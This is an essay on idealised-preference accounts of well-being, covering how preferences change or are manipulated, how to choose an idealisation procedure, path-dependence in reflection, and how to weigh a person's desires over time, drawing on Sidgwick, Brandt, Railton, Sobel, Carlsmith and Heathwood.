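# Preference change and manipulation in idealised-preference accounts of benefit

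## What it means to define a person's good by idealised preferences

In philosophy, a person's good, or well-being, is how well her life goes for her, as distinct from what is morally good or good for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and help its recipients, though whether it also benefits the giver is an open question.

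An idealised-preference account holds that something is good for a person if, and because, she would want it for herself under improved conditions of information and reflection. The imagined version of her in those conditions is her ideal self, and the steps from the actual person to the ideal self are the idealisation procedure. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* defines a similar but wider view, about value in general, and leaves open which attitudes count (desires, judgments, plans, commitments) and what the idealising involves. Most disputes within this family of theories are about those two questions. Writers in the field use "desire", "want" and "preference" loosely; strictly, a preference compares two things, but the difference matters little here.

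### Getting what you want

The theory grew out of a simpler one, that getting what you want is good for you. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the usual form, in which fulfilling a desire benefits a person, frustrating it harms her, and a stronger desire makes the benefit or harm larger. A desire is fulfilled when the thing she wanted comes about, even if she does not feel satisfied or never finds out. Most versions also count only what she wants for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only so that she can ski. She has to cancel her trip, so she gains nothing when it snows.

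The main reason to tie a person's good to her wants is that the alternative looks alienating. Heathwood remarks that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that don't interest her and never will. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, adds that the link to desire explains why a person's good matters to her. The theory also suits people who want values to fit into a scientific picture of the world, since wants are psychological facts. And it can accommodate many of the goods that rival theories recognise. Nearly everybody wants friendship and knowledge, so on this theory nearly everybody benefits from them. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they do no good to the rare person who truly has no interest in either as that they do. A believer in objective goods will reject that verdict, so this last argument does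 more to defend the theory than to show that it is true.

### What ignorance does to the simple view

The standard counterexample comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man who wants a gin and tonic thinks the petrol in front of him is gin, so he wants to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams was asking what the man has reason to do, and concluded that a desire resting on a false belief gives him no reason. The same point applies to the man's good, because satisfying this desire would not benefit him at all. The natural repair is to define his good by what he would want if he knew what was in the bottle.

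The petrol case supports idealisation less than it seems to. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, observes that the man is wrong only about the means. He wants gin and mistakes the petrol for it, so a theory that counts only what he wants for its own sake already gives the right answer. Heathwood offers a harder case, in which a man longs for a slice of cherry pie for its own sake and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. A defender of actual desires can still reply that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires.

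Sobel's own examples raise further problems for the simple view. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Someone else has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. Neither is mistaken about means. The woman wants a marriage that exists only in her imagination, and the other person is indifferent to pineapple without knowing what it tastes like. If people's wants are to settle what is good for them, it seems those wants should be for things as they really are.

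### From Sidgwick's forecast to Railton's advice

The idea goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, he started from Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and objected that what a man desires may disappoint him once he has it. Sidgwick proposed to identify the good with what a person would desire if she thought it attainable and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. On this account, her good on the whole is what she would desire if she foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of every course of action open to her. Sidgwick valued this definition because it relied only on actual or hypothetical facts and assumed no prior judgment of value, but he ultimately preferred one that included a requirement of reason to pursue one's good.

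In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced the forecast with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts her desires with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise. Brandt barred prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods from the process, because each could introduce somebody's values. He accepted that a desire learned so early that no fact can shift it therefore counts as rational. Sennett objects that the desire of a compulsive eater who knows all the dangers also counts as rational.

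Even if the idealising procedure works perfectly, the ideal self's wants may suit the ideal self's life rather than the actual person's. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, would have come to love caviar if he had trained his palate, but giving him caviar without that training does not benefit him. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose ideal self has learned the joy of proving theorems. The ideal self wants a hard problem to work on, but we can infer little from this about what would make the labourer's life go well.

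Peter Railton's answer is known as the advice model. In the 1986 essay "Moral Realism", reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), he imagines an idealised version of a person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no errors in reasoning from ends to means. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

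Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a miserable traveller who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and does not know it. Milk would make him worse, and clear fluids would soon make him better. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy the clear fluids and what will happen if he goes without them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. The account works only if the ideal self wishes the actual person well, which is awkward to include in a definition of a person's good because wishing someone well already means wanting what is good for her.

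### The words "and because"

Suppose that a person's ideal self always wants exactly what is good for her. The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks a version of the question in Plato's *Euthyphro*: is the thing good for her because her ideal self would choose it, or would her ideal self choose it because it is good for her? On a constitutive reading, the ideal preference makes the thing good. On an evidential reading, the thing is good independently of the ideal preference, and the ideal self is an excellent judge of what is good. Two people could agree on every case of benefit and still disagree about which reading is correct. The words "and because" commit an idealised-preference account to the constitutive reading.

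David Enoch, as Sobel reports him, has argued that this commitment undermines the idealising. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it noon, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if a person's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why we should correct them. Sobel replies that the correction does have something to get right, namely what each option would be like to live with, and that this is an ordinary fact with no value built into it. Tasting ice creams carefully, with a clean palate between flavours, improves a person's grasp of how each one tastes without assuming that she ought to like any particular flavour. The reply works well for that kind of idealisation, but Sobel admits that a procedure loses this defence to the extent that it cannot produce an accurate forecast.

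Railton, the usual example of an idealiser, does not fit the constitutive reading neatly. In "Moral Realism", clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would have a certain want. Railton writes that the interest explains the ideal want, "not the other way around". The ideal self still matters, since the facts in question are the ones that would lead it to its advice.

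Someone can also defer to people's preferences without holding either view of their good. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that an economist may do so out of respect for autonomy or modesty about knowing what is good for others.

Whether a person's preferences constitute her good or are only evidence of it matters once those preferences can change. If they are only evidence, someone who tampers with them makes the evidence unreliable but leaves her good unchanged. If they constitute her good, someone who changes them may also change what is good for her.

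### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

Some changes in what a person wants don't raise that problem, because they result only from a change in belief. Suppose a walker prefers the coast path to the inland path because she thinks it is drier. When she hears that the coast path has flooded, she prefers the inland one, but she still wants dry feet. Now suppose a sociable man reads in a letter that his brother has died, and for years afterwards would rather be alone. Like the walker, he learned a fact, but his new preference does not follow from that fact together with something he already wanted. The letter changed a fundamental preference, one that he held for its own sake.

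An idealisation procedure gives a person more information, which can cause either kind of change, and philosophers disagree about whether both should count. Thoma supposes that full information would leave her with no further desire to read and learn. She argues that this shows nothing about whether learning is in her interest now, while she is ignorant. She proposes that the ideal reasoning start from a person's current interests and correct her mistakes without changing her fundamental interests. Sobel is more permissive and counts a new desire for pineapple that someone would gain by tasting it. Thoma's rule could also cover this case if the person wanted pleasant tastes all along, which is believable. It is much less believable that someone who undergoes a religious conversion or finds a vocation had an underlying desire for it from the start.

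### Wanting to want

People also have preferences about their preferences, which philosophers call higher-order preferences. For example, a smoker might want a cigarette but wish she didn't. Railton's account also involves a preference about preferences, but the ideal self holds it about what the actual self wants.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference she has or of the way she came to have it. She can approve of one but not the other, as when a woman is glad that she loves the piano but resents the years of bullying that produced that love. Endorsement also does not automatically carry authority. A smoker's wish to be rid of her craving is itself a desire with its own history, and Sobel notes Michael Smith's argument that theories that build everything out of desires provide no good reason to rank a second-order desire above a stronger desire.

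Reflective equilibrium is the stable state a person reaches by adjusting her particular judgments and her general principles until they fit together. Say a nurse believes that money should never decide where she works, but also feels that she was right to leave her last hospital for better pay. When she notices the conflict, she might soften the principle, so that money may decide when her children need it, or she might conclude that the move was a mistake. Either change may conflict with something else she believes, so she continues until she sees no reason to revise further. Unlike Brandt's procedure, in which only facts and logic can correct a desire, this one allows her to correct one value in light of another. There may be more than one stable state she could reach.

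### Changing the person to fit the world

If benefit is the satisfaction of preferences, one can benefit a person either by changing the world to satisfy her preferences or by changing her preferences to ones the world already satisfies.

Ana rents a flat in the city and wants, more than anything, to farm in the valley where she grew up. A benefactor could buy her the land, or he could pay for a much cheaper treatment that would remove all her interest in the valley and make her want exactly the life she has. Either way, she ends up with what she wants. Idealising her preferences does not obviously help to distinguish the two cases, because the treatment changes a fundamental preference without leaving her with a false belief that better information could correct. Her ideal self before the treatment would want her to have the farm, while her ideal self afterwards, equally well informed, would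 want her to stay in the flat and might be grateful for the treatment.

Sidgwick saw this difficulty, writing that one of the worst effects of some conduct is that it makes people desire their lesser good more than their greater. A man who never recovers from that condition, he wrote, dies "a contented pig". Sidgwick's remedy was to ask what the person would want now, before the change, if she could foresee the consequences of every option. This test rules out the treatment for Ana, but it also lets her present preferences rule out any other change in the person she becomes.

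## Choosing the procedure that idealises the preferences

The treatment that makes Ana content with her flat changes what she wants, but so does an idealisation procedure, which starts with the actual person and ends with someone who prefers different things. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith points out that blows to the head and brainwashing change people's values too, and that enough rewiring could make anybody want to eat bricks. Nobody would conclude that eating bricks had been good for that person all along. A defender of an idealised-preference account therefore has to say which changes improve a person's preferences and which merely replace them.

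On the constitutive reading, the idealising procedure defines what is good for a person. We therefore cannot choose the procedure by counting a change in her preferences as an improvement if it brings them closer to what is good for her.

### Three candidate procedures

The most popular procedure is to give the person full and vivid information. Shemmer illustrates how much this demands with a choice between two films. To choose sensibly, the person has to know about both films and be capable of understanding what she learns. To know how each film would affect her, she has to have seen both. When the choice is between lives, the ideal self must have experienced every life open to the actual person.

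The other two candidates are Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and reflective equilibrium. Cognitive psychotherapy is less demanding because it only tests existing desires against the facts, while in reflective equilibrium a person can also revise some values in light of others. The three procedures can give different results in an ordinary case.

Pavel is recovering from an operation and refuses to let his sister look after him, because he learned as a child that accepting help is shameful. With full information, he would know what it is like to be cared for by someone who is glad to do it, and he might come to want that. In Brandt's procedure, he would repeatedly go over the facts about his recovery and his sister's feelings, but such an old aversion might survive this and so count as rational. In reflective equilibrium, he would notice that he thinks no less of the neighbours he helps,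 and would have to give up either his shame or his good opinion of them. Whether his sister's care would be good for Pavel may therefore depend on which procedure we choose.

### Why correct the preferences at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) develops his doubt about correcting people's desires into what Sobel calls a dilemma. Theorists have a natural rationale for counting actual desires, but doing so gets many cases wrong, and they lose that rationale if they idealise the desires to get more cases right.

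Besides the comparison with a watch that makes the time true, Enoch's case includes replies to two defences of idealising. The first defence is that idealising gives the right verdicts. Enoch replies that many different theories could be built to match the same verdicts, so a theory needs something more in its favour. The second appeals to ordinary practice, in which we trust our desires more when we know their objects better. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. If so, the practice fits the evidential reading better than the constitutive one. But Enoch concedes that the objection does not apply to someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary notion of value. Sobel observes that several leading idealisers, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so the concession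 greatly weakens the argument.

Sobel's own answer, that idealising improves the person's forecast of each option, rests on the claim that a desire that depends on misunderstanding its object, like the one for marriage to the high-school sweetheart, is in a sense not a desire for that object at all. Someone who thinks that getting what we want is good for us should care whether the desire is for the real thing. Sobel also denies that a good is alien to us merely because we do not want it yet. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give them new desires. Dorsey goes further, arguing that the central idea of subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes make things good for her, requires idealisation, though not of the usual kind.

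Sobel's answer is convincing about information, but idealisers often also want the ideal self to be calm, empathetic and consistent. Those traits need a separate defence unless they make the forecast more accurate. The comparison with tasting ice cream also depends on the taster being able to try the peach, clean her palate and try the liquorice without acquiring new tastes.

### Can one judge compare every life?

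Connie Rosati argued that choosing between lives is different. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper on full-information accounts, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Whoever makes this choice is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An ideal self who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

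Rosati also asks why the actual person should care what the ideal self wants. For example, a woman who lacks empathy may freely tell her friends about their faults. Her ideal self needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, but because she has none, she may not care what her ideal self wants for her. Shemmer reports that Rosati is unsure how much this objection proves. Rosati allows that the ideal self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that its standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person seek a better view.

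Rosati makes the related complaint that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu replies, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that we can count a person's ideals among her motivations. This reply covers the ideals she has now, but not those she would acquire from the procedure.

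Sobel raised a similar problem about comparing lives in a 1994 paper. His argument assumes that we can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make us unable to experience another without bias. In his example, the ideal self has to know what every possible first kiss would be like for the actual person. After the first few, she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anybody would, so living the lives one after another doesn't give her the information she needs.

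One possible repair is to have the ideal self live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, sets out Sobel's reasons for rejecting this. (The post compares these theories with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, so the recovered memories may not equip her to judge it. The process might also drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who did might be too different from the original person to set the standard for that person's good.

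The worry about insanity is the weaker of these objections. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, the writer gwern rejects it as anthropomorphism, since an imaginary judge need not have human frailties. The objection about memory is harder to dismiss, because even a judge without those frailties would have to reach her verdict from some point of view. Amnesia keeps earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones, but the mixture of memories she has at the end still affects how she compares the lives.

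Some critics deny that the judge has to live the lives. According to gwern, Anton Tupa thinks it would be enough to know sufficient facts about a life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, argues in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that someone who has lived a life may be a worse judge of it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin a great idea, and he does not want this to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather use his current values to judge the experiences, including the experience of having new desires fulfilled. This handles the heroin case, but it means that every later change is judged by present values, as in Sidgwick's test.

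Another repair replaces the single judge with a parliament. Several versions of the person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade. No member has to live more than one life, so there is no need for amnesia. crazy88 and Muehlhauser recommend the parliament as a way to estimate what someone values, and accept that it may be inadequate as a definition of value. None of its members can compare their life with all the others, and the result depends on which versions are included. A commenter on the post also asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept it as a way to compare well-being between people.

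Norlin suggests that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information in the strict sense, which requires knowing everything there is to know about the options. We could instead ask what a person would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing. This avoids relying on a judge who could not exist and keeps the ideal self recognisably human. But someone with limited capacities cannot take in everything, so we also have to say which facts she learns, in what order, and how she should respond when they leave her torn.

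### Three ways to fix the procedure

Carlsmith divides the possible answers into three groups. We might choose the procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, by consulting the attitudes she has now, or by consulting the attitudes she would have if idealised.

For the first approach, the natural choice is to give the person full information, since she then has nothing left to learn about the world. Carlsmith worries that anybody with full information would be too alien to have authority over us. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with patterns of light that the actual Carlsmith cannot understand. We would hesitate to consult a similarly enhanced former dog about whether to euthanise the original dog, and it is not obvious why humans are different.

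A more basic problem would arise even if the ideal self were quite familiar. A person cannot learn from information alone how to settle conflicts between her fundamental preferences. If Pavel knew everything about being cared for and about managing alone, he would still have to decide how much each matters to him. Shemmer describes an ideal self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Another ideal self with the same information could remain an unbeliever, and the requirement of full information favours neither.

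Reflective equilibrium is supposed to settle such conflicts, but the result depends on how much weight a person gives to each consideration. She may, for example, find a simple principle attractive and also have strong intuitions against it. Carlsmith considers using the weights that work in science, where we can check the answers, but it is unclear why they should carry over to values if there is no independent truth to check against. Similarly, an idealiser who asks what a person would want when calm has to explain why the preferences she has in the grip of strong emotion should count for less. Each of these choices puts a value judgment into the procedure, and the person whose good is in question may not share it.

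The second approach uses the person's own views about how to reflect, which avoids imposing an outsider's values. If she trusts long walks and the advice of old friends, her ideal self will have taken many walks and consulted those friends often. But her views about reflection may conflict as badly as her other preferences do. Carlsmith compares this to a group that cannot agree on a voting system and decides to choose one by voting in the best way. Her views may also change with the weather or with what she has been reading, in which case it is doubtful that she has a settled method.

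This approach also gives higher-order preferences an authority they may not deserve. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't have it. If we build her ideal self according to her wish, the sadistic desire disappears. That seems right, but probably because we disapprove of sadism. A man might love music but wish he didn't, because his parents taught him that it was sinful. The same rule would remove his love of music. Most of us would want to hear more before agreeing that his life would go better without it, even though his preferences have the same structure as Harriet's.

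Moreover, if a person's present views determine the right procedure, she cannot be wrong about which procedure to use. Yet people seem to discover such mistakes. Someone who learns that her favourite method of reflection would make her abandon a friendship may decide that the method is flawed. Others favour methods that would settle their beliefs early and shut out anything that might disturb those beliefs. Arguably, they would not choose those methods if they were better informed.

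The third approach asks what procedure the person would choose if she were idealised. This is circular, because we need a procedure to idealise her before she can choose one. We could break the circle by stipulating a first procedure, but then we can ask whether she would still accept it after further thought. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years and checking each other's reasoning, and asks why not a hundred copies or a billion years. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, at least if the result is supposed to constitute her good. Someone who only wants better advice than she can give herself can stop much sooner.

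### Approval from the resulting self

It might still seem possible to escape the circle by choosing a procedure that the resulting ideal self would approve of. A person who had reflected in this way would look back and agree that it was the right way to reflect.

But bad procedures pass this test easily. A sect might put recruits through months of isolation and repetition, after which they believe that obedience to the leader is the highest good. They would then say that the training opened their eyes, because it led them to value obedience. In general, someone who gets new values from a procedure can judge by those values that the change was for the better. Her approval would be good evidence for the procedure only if bad procedures seldom produced such approval. The test also leaves open Carlsmith's question of whether a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists has taught them something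 or brainwashed them.

The resulting self's disapproval of the procedure is more informative than its approval. If a woman finishes a long course of reflection and is appalled by what it has done to her, a defender of the procedure needs to explain her reaction. Her disapproval is not conclusive, since the procedure might have made her unreasonably hard to please. Approval by the resulting self is at most a modest requirement that rules out some procedures but leaves many others.

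### The same two books in opposite orders

Reflection is path-dependent when its end point depends on the order in which information and experiences arrive. This is a problem even for people who agree about what the ideal self should know.

Ines has to choose between a research post at a remote observatory and a modest job in her home town, where her friends live. She cares about achievement and about companionship, and has never decided how they compare. She plans to read an essay arguing that the best lives accomplish something difficult, and a novel about a celebrated scientist who has nobody to talk to. Neither misleads her about any fact.

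If she reads the essay first, she comes to think of her life mainly in terms of the work she could do. The novel then moves her, but she takes it as a story about a man who neglected his friends needlessly, and resolves to write more letters from the observatory. If she reads the novel first, she comes to see being among people who know her as the centre of a good life. The heroes of the essay then strike her as lonely, and she concludes that an argument in their favour must have a false premise.

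Both versions of Ines have read both books, and each has reached a reflective equilibrium. Each can also explain where the other went wrong. The first thinks the second was carried away by a sad story, and the second thinks the first fell for a clever argument.

A simple numerical model shows why the order matters. Suppose Ines gives achievement a weight between 0 and 1 and companionship the rest, starting at 0.5. The essay pulls her towards 1 and the novel towards 0. Each book moves her half of the remaining distance, or only a tenth if she already leans against it. If she reads the essay first, she goes to 0.75 and then, after the novel, to 0.675. If she reads the novel first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.325. The two versions of her stay apart even if each keeps rereading the books in the same alternating order, with the first ending up moving between about 0.82 and 0.91 and the second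 between about 0.09 and 0.18.

Now suppose that each book always moves her half of the remaining distance, whatever she thinks when she picks it up. With enough rereading, both versions end up moving between one third and two thirds, and it no longer matters which book came first. In the original case, the difference lasts because the first book changes how she reads the second.

An idealiser might therefore require Ines to read each book with the same openness. But in reflective equilibrium, people are supposed to judge new claims partly by what they already accept, so this would mean choosing a different procedure. The idealiser could also have her read the books in both orders, with amnesia in between, but someone would then have to decide how to combine the two results.

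### Hoping for convergence

The two versions of Ines might stop disagreeing if they reflected for long enough. They could read many more books, live in both places and argue with each other, and they might end up wanting the same life. If most reasonable procedures led to the same preferences, we would not need to choose between them.

Carlsmith offers this as a possibility but gives no evidence for it. It seems most likely for preferences that depend on things people share, such as the wish to avoid severe pain. It is harder to believe for preferences about religion or vocation, where early commitments affect what a person later finds persuasive. Even convergence would not show that a person's values had improved. Carlsmith imagines an idea so powerful that it takes over every version of a person on the way to full information. These versions would all agree, but perhaps only because the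 idea had captured them.

Some people argue that a person loses nothing by acting as if idealisation procedures converge. If they do converge, she gains by following one, and if they don't, no result is better than any other. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this holds only for someone whose values are still unformed. A person with firm convictions might give up something she cares about deeply for a result that another equally good procedure would have reversed.

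### Living with some indeterminacy

A more modest response is to accept that there is sometimes no answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares a person's well-being with baldness. Some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but the word "bald" is still useful. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can say the two lives are incomparable for her.

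We could adopt the rule that one option is better for a person than another if every acceptable procedure would lead her to prefer it, and that there is no fact about which is better if acceptable procedures disagree. Suppose a third employer offers Ines tedious work in a city where she knows nobody. Both versions of her would prefer either of the other jobs, so this one is worse for her than both. But under this rule, there is no fact about whether the observatory or the home town is better for her.

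To apply the rule, we still have to say which procedures are acceptable. If the sect's training counts, all the procedures will agree on very little. But we can exclude indoctrination and head injuries without deciding whether a cool hour is better than a hot one, just as we can tell that some heads are clearly bald without counting hairs. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the brick-eater. None of the selves he could plausibly become through reflection wants to eat bricks, so devoting his life to it would be a mistake, however much those selves disagree about other things.

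Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a similarly modest theory. He distinguishes actual, informed and ideal preferences, and bases his theory on the informed ones. These rest on accurate information and considered judgment about the options at hand. They must also be reasonably consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C normally prefers A to C. Fumagalli does not require complete information or unlimited cognitive ability, so his theory does not need a judge who has lived every possible life. The amount of information required can vary from one choice to another.

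Critics object that we can often reconstruct a person's informed preferences in several conflicting ways. Fumagalli replies that requiring preferences to be informed and consistent at least narrows the possibilities, and that we can often work with a range when more than one remains. For instance, if a person would pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how a seller describes it, an economist can estimate the least and the most she would pay. He also draws on the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as clearly better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with features of the situation that should not matter, and she is not making a demonstrable mistake, they treat the question as unsettled.

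This works well when a person's aims stay fixed and the way someone presents a choice to her affects how she pursues them. Fumagalli trusts informed and consistent preferences because satisfying them tends to serve people's own goals better, and protects them from the sure losses that circular preferences can cause. But the two versions of Ines have different goals, even though both are consistent and equally well informed. One would accept a pay cut to work at the observatory, while the other would work there only for a large bonus. A range wide enough to cover them both includes positive and negative values, so we cannot tell from it whether getting the post would benefit her.

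This indeterminacy also need not last. Suppose a friend lends Ines the essay before she has read either book. Before the loan, the procedures that start from Ines as she is at the time are divided. Once she has read the essay, most of them favour the observatory, so the friend has settled what is good for her by choosing which book to lend.

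## Weighing the preferences a person has at different times

The book that Ines's friend lent her changed what her ideal self would want. Such changes can also happen without anyone else's involvement, because tastes and convictions shift with age. If we idealise a woman at twenty, at forty and at seventy, we get three well-informed ideal selves who may want different things for her.

This is the "too many voices" objection from Sobel (1994), *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. crazy88 and Muehlhauser consider three replies to it. We could let the ideal self of one particular date decide, but any date seems arbitrary. We could combine the ideal selves' verdicts, but then we have to compare a gain as judged by the twenty-year-old with a loss as judged by the seventy-year-old, which is much like comparing gains and losses between two people. Or we could say that the ideal selves will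 all agree, but that is a substantial claim that needs defending. They add that the objection applies equally to an AI system meant to act on a person's extrapolated wishes. Even in their parliament of selves, somebody would have to decide how many seats each period of the person's life gets.

### A roller coaster and a Russian estate

Richard Brandt gives the example of a child who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster, but who can't stand roller coasters by the time he turns fifty. Hardly anyone thinks his family should make him ride one because he wanted to as a boy. Heathwood (2006) reports in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that Brandt decided no desire theory could handle unstable desires, and gave up on such theories altogether. In Heathwood's own version of the case, the desire lasts well into adulthood, so we can't be dismissing it only because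 a child has it. A man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before the party his tastes change for good and he wants easy listening. Playing him rock and roll still seems a mistake.

A case in Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) counts in favour of the opposite view. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her to regard the man who asks as a later self who has taken her husband's place. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent. His judgment is unimpaired, unlike that of a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told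 a friend to withhold. Parfit thinks his wife might still feel that consenting would betray the young man she married.

Parfit is discussing the wife's obligation, and her promise could bind her even if keeping it made her husband worse off. The outcome also affects the peasants. To use the case as a test of benefit, we have to set aside the promise and the peasants' interests and ask whether giving away the land is better for the nobleman himself.

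The boy's desire also seems to differ in kind from the nobleman's. Most children who look forward to a ride at fifty assume they will still enjoy it, so the boy probably wants the ride only if he still wants it when the day comes. The nobleman wants the land given away even if he later changes his mind. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) quotes Parfit's remark that his own youthful desire to be a poet "was not conditional on its own persistence". If the boy's desire was conditional, we can rightly ignore it once he no longer wants the ride. But this doesn't tell us what to do about unconditional desires, and the man who wanted rock and roll may have had one.

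### Wanting it now and wanting it then

The simplest rule, which Sidgwick's test follows, is that only a person's present preferences count. A sensible reason for this rule is that we can only deliberate with the preferences we have, and if we care about our later selves, our present preferences already include that concern.

The rule makes benefit depend on when we ask. The ride at fifty counts as good for Brandt's child while he is a boy, but not once he is fifty. Giving away the land counts as good for the nobleman on the day he signs and bad on the day he wants to revoke the gift. This is acceptable in a theory of choice, because each choice happens on one date, but a theory of benefit should determine whether the ride is good for the person whose life contains it. Heathwood adds a case in which the present self is plainly a poor guide. Someone wants pushpin, a trivial game, but will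 lose interest after a day and want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently instead of poetry would not make him better off.

Heathwood's remedy, concurrentism, counts a desire as satisfied only if the person wants the thing when she gets it. On this view, the man at the party benefits from easy listening, and the pushpin player benefits from poetry, which he will want nearly every day of his life. The fifty-year-old does not benefit from the roller coaster. Concurrentism also favours the older nobleman's preference, because by the time the peasants take over the estate he no longer wants them to have it. In an idealised-preference account, the corresponding rule would be to use the preferences of the person's ideal self at the time the thing happens.

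*Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (Dorsey 2011) describes a man who, in January 2010, wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, and in 2012 someone forces him to climb it anyway. He never wants the climb and has it at the same time, so a concurrentist can simply say that he gets no benefit. A theorist who rejects concurrentism has to explain when the climb benefits him, if it does.

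Concurrentism is most convincing for experiences like these, which a person lives through at a particular time. Its implications for the estate are less clear, because the young nobleman's desire is about what will happen to the land for decades. Heathwood admits that he has not settled whether a present desire about the future can count as satisfied while the person still has it. If it can, the young man benefits because the peasants will get the land.

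Heathwood prefers a theory on which a person benefits when she believes that she is getting what she wants. On this theory, it is good for the boy to look forward to his ride for years, and good for the man to learn at fifty that there won't be one. This accounts for the change of mind, but it also implies that lying to the boy about the ride would do him as much good as telling him the truth.

### Sudden passions and long projects

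Concurrentists also have to say how much each desire counts. A desire's strength matters, and how long the person has had it might matter too, though Heathwood notes that desire theorists agree less about duration than about strength. Simple concurrentism, as Mariqueo-Russell calls it in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023), weighs a desire by its strength at the moment of fulfilment and ignores its duration.

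Mariqueo-Russell argues that simple concurrentism gets fleeting and fluctuating desires wrong. A driver in a rage badly wants to shout at another motorist. For years he has also had a moderate desire to finish writing a book. On this view, shouting benefits him more than finishing the book would. And if his enthusiasm dips just before he writes the last word, finishing does him much less good than it would have done moments earlier.

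A defender can reply that the driver's urge only feels strong. How strongly we feel a desire is often a poor guide to its real strength. Most people very much want to keep their jobs, for example, but seldom feel that desire. Mariqueo-Russell accepts the distinction but thinks it makes the bad verdicts rarer without eliminating them, because the real strength of a desire also changes over time.

Desires can change in strength while they are being fulfilled, as when someone loves the start of a roller-coaster ride and regrets it on the steep part. Heathwood responds by treating desires as momentary, so that a long experience satisfies a series of them. Mariqueo-Russell points out that if each moment lasts a second, a ninety-minute football match satisfies 5,400 desires, while reaching the summit of Everest satisfies one. The desire for the summit would have to be enormously strong to matter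 as much as the match.

Mariqueo-Russell's alternative is a stability-adjusted theory, in which the benefit of fulfilling a desire depends on its average strength over the time the person has it, and increases with the length of that time. These could be combined by multiplying average strength by a factor that grows with duration, but by less each year, so that weak old desires do not easily outweigh strong new ones. Suppose the urge to shout has a strength of 9 and lasts five minutes, while the desire to finish the book averages 5 over six years but has fallen to 2 on the last day. Simple concurrentism gives 9 for shouting and 2 for the book. If the factor is 1 for five minutes and 4 for six years, the adjusted theory gives 9 for shouting and 20 for the book.

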